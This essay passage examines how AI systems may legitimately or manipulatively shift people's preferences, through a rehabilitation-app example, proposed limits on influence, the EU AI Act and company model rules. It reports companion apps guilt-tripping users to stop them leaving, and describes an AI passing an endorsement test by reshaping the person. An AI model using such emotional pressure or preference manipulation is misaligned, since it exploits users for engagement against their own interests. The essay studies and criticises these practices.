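In 2017, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued for "boosts", which build people's ability to make their own decisions. A nudge works with people's existing weaknesses and usually stops working when someone removes it. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so it is hard to deliver in secret, and the person keeps the skill afterwards. Teaching a patient to do their exercises at a fixed daily cue is a boost, while moving their reminder to a more effective hour is a nudge.

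Boosts teach a skill, and learning one takes effort from someone who is already short of it. A tired patient might refuse the lesson but accept an easier session. Easing the task is also the only one of the three approaches that can directly help a patient who is happy with their current level of patience. It makes sense to ease the task first and teach skills to patients who want them. Altering patience should be reserved for people who ask for it, since it changes the standard by which they would judge the result.

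Formal work on AI has begun to account for such changes. Kanwal and Tran describe a framework by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) that treats what a person wants as part of the state of the world, which the AI's actions can alter. Some older methods of training AI to follow people's preferences turn out to favour what a person wanted before the AI arrived, while others favour what the person says they want after interacting with it.

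Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule under which the AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. The rule is more useful in the patient's case. If the standards are discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, it allows help that halves the burden every night and forbids both kinds of one-night help.

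Kanwal and Tran would rather regulate influence than try to avoid it. They propose five limits:

- The AI should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
- The person should still endorse the course of events at the end of it.
- The AI should not shift preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not add to the factual errors on which preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

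The limit on the size of a shift compares what people come to want under the AI's policy, $\pi$, with what they would have wanted under a baseline policy, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le\delta_{\max}\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_t\Delta(t)\le B.$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time $t$, $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, $\delta_{\max}$ caps the shift at any one time and $B$ caps the total. Suppose the only relevant preference is the patient's discount factor, which would stay at 0.8 without the app. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.05, the app could raise it to 0.85, but a patient five steps from recovery needs more than about 0.864 to carry on. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.1, the app could raise it to 0.9, which is enough, and a $B$ of 0.3 would allow a shift of that size on three evenings.

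The formula requires a designer to set a limit on influence, but it doesn't determine what that limit should be. The baseline is also open to dispute. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor's influence might be compared with a human tutor's. Similarly, an app's influence could be compared with a physiotherapist's. They admit that a baseline of no intervention also protects harmful preferences, such as those involved in addiction.

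The test of final endorsement has to be combined with the other limits, because an AI could otherwise pass it by turning someone into a person who approves of what the AI did. A stricter version would require the patient to endorse the help both before it starts and after it ends. The rule about factual errors would separately exclude any help that works only because the patient wrongly expects it to last.

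### Staying with the goal and staying with the app

A company can meet every condition so far and still have a reason to keep people who would be better off leaving. It usually wants to keep the patient as a customer, which fits the patient's goal of a working shoulder while the app is helping. Their interests diverge when the patient recovers, switches to a better programme or sensibly gives up.

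The word "disengagement" makes it easy to confuse quitting an app with quitting a goal, because a software company may use it for anyone who opens the app less often. An AI penalized for every drop in use would have tried to bring back people in the diabetes trial who had learned what they needed and carried on alone. A streak has the same flaw if it resets when a patient exercises at the pool without their phone.

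Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, show what can happen when a business depends on people staying. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells in popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies put emotional pressure on the user, for instance by making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In the team's experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation longer, mostly through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Some participants also said the tactics made them more inclined to abandon the app. The experiments measured how many minutes people stayed after saying goodbye, so they don't show that anyone stayed for months. Still, a rehabilitation app could easily use the same technique, for example by telling a user "Your shoulder is counting on you" when they try to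 end a session.

A developer can keep its own interests separate from the patient's by scoring the AI on the strength of the patient's shoulder, or on whether patients say months later that they got what they wanted. A patient who recovers and deletes the app should then count as a complete success.

### The law and the companies' own rules

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them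 vulnerable.

The EU adopted an amendment to the Act on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendment postponed other parts of the Act, but according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, it rolled back nothing that already applied. It also added two prohibited practices to the existing eight, and these took effect on 2 December 2026.

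Most of the cases above fall outside the ban because it requires significant harm. An app that secretly made someone in rehabilitation more patient, and so got them to do some useful arm raises, would probably be legal. One that deceived them into exercising until a tendon tore might not be. The Act's preamble also says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, provided that the treatment follows medical standards such as explicit consent. A clinic's app could rely on that passage more easily than a fitness company's.

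AI companies have written stricter rules for their own models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution under which its Claude models should not optimize for engagement or reliance. The models may accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and should distinguish someone who just wants working code from someone who wants to learn to program. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under this rule, the assistant should support people's ties to the wider world and not foster isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

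These documents state intentions and are not evidence of how the models behave. They also deal more with reliance on the assistant than with persistence at a goal, so a model could follow both and still talk a patient out of a sensible decision to stop. Anthropic's test is the most relevant to the patient's case, but the dispute between Sunstein and Sugden applies to it too, because a patient may endorse a push after reflecting on Sunday and refuse the same push after reflecting just as carefully on Thursday.
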